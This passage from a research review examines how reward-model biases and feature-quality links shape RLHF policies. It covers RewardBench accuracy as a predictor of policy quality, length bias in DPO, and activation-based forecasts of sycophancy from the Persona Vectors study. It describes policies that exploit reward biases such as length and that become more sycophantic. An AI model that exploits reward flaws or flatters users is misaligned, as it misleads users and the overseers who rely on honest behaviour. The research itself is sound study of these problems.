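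The feature also became more common when the team trained ordinary language models, without the link, on a reward model that did favour it. Either a biased reward model or a policy that ties a feature to quality is therefore enough to make the feature more common.

Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately and leave open whether such links arise in normal training. Milder ones surely do, since longer answers often contain more useful detail. In these experiments, measuring the covariance between the feature and the reward on the policy's own responses would have revealed the increase, whatever its cause.

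### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than it predicted PPO results. Lamparth and colleagues describe three other tests of how well benchmark results carry over to policies.

Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic of these experiments. They trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of label noise, then optimised a policy against each one. To measure how much quality the policy lost, they treated each of the other reward models in turn as the true standard. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (0.67 with a moderate KL penalty). Reward models with similar accuracy produced noticeably different policies. Adding more responses per prompt to the benchmark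 raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

Ivison and colleagues (2024) compared four reward models, built from Tulu 2 at two sizes, by using each to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average performance, while one that scored 73.6 produced the best policy. The evidence for this reversal is weak because the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, each average came from a single run, and training with the larger reward models used a smaller KL coefficient.

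Shen and colleagues (2023) gave a reward model extra training on contrasting instructions, which changed its accuracy on preference tests by at most one point. Human raters still found the policy trained with it more useful, at 57.8% compared with 50.9% for the policy trained with the original reward model.

Benchmark accuracy therefore helps avoid weak reward models but is much less useful for choosing between good ones. It is even less useful for predicting a particular bias, because a correct ranking is weak evidence of which features produced it.

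Measurements on fixed responses can also miss a bias that appears only in responses sampled from the policy. Park and colleagues (2024), whose work Lamparth and colleagues summarise, examined policies trained with direct preference optimisation. The reward implied by the policy's probabilities correlated only weakly with length on the original preference data, but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy. A length penalty made responses shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in the implied reward on the policy's samples.

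### Forecasting behaviour from activations

The best evidence that concept directions can predict the effects of training comes from a study that did not use reward models. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) extracted directions for traits such as sycophancy from two open language models, then fine-tuned the models on a range of datasets. The more a model's activations shifted along a trait's direction during fine-tuning, the more strongly the model showed that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

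That shift can only be measured after training, but the researchers also predicted it beforehand. They ran the training responses and the model's own responses to the same prompts through the model, and compared how far each set lay along the direction. A larger difference predicted a larger change in the trait. They used the model's own responses as a baseline because sycophantic training data will change a model little if it already writes sycophantically.

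These forecasts concern supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate fixed responses. When a model is trained on a reward, the policy generates the responses and the reward model determines which ones become more likely. A developer could adapt the method by sampling several responses to each prompt, scoring them with the reward model, and testing whether the high-scoring ones lie further along the policy's sycophancy direction. This would apply the theory's covariance rule with an activation as the feature. However, the direction would come from the policy, whereas the steering tests of reward models use a direction in the reward model.

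*Persona Vectors* therefore supports the general idea of forecasting from activations but gives little evidence on whether a reward model's steering slope predicts a policy's behaviour. The experiments on length penalties, best-of-64 selection and unbiased reward models don't settle that either, because none of them compared steering slopes with text-edit effects as predictors of the same trained policies' behaviour. Such a comparison would need many policies trained on different reward models, with both measurements made before training.
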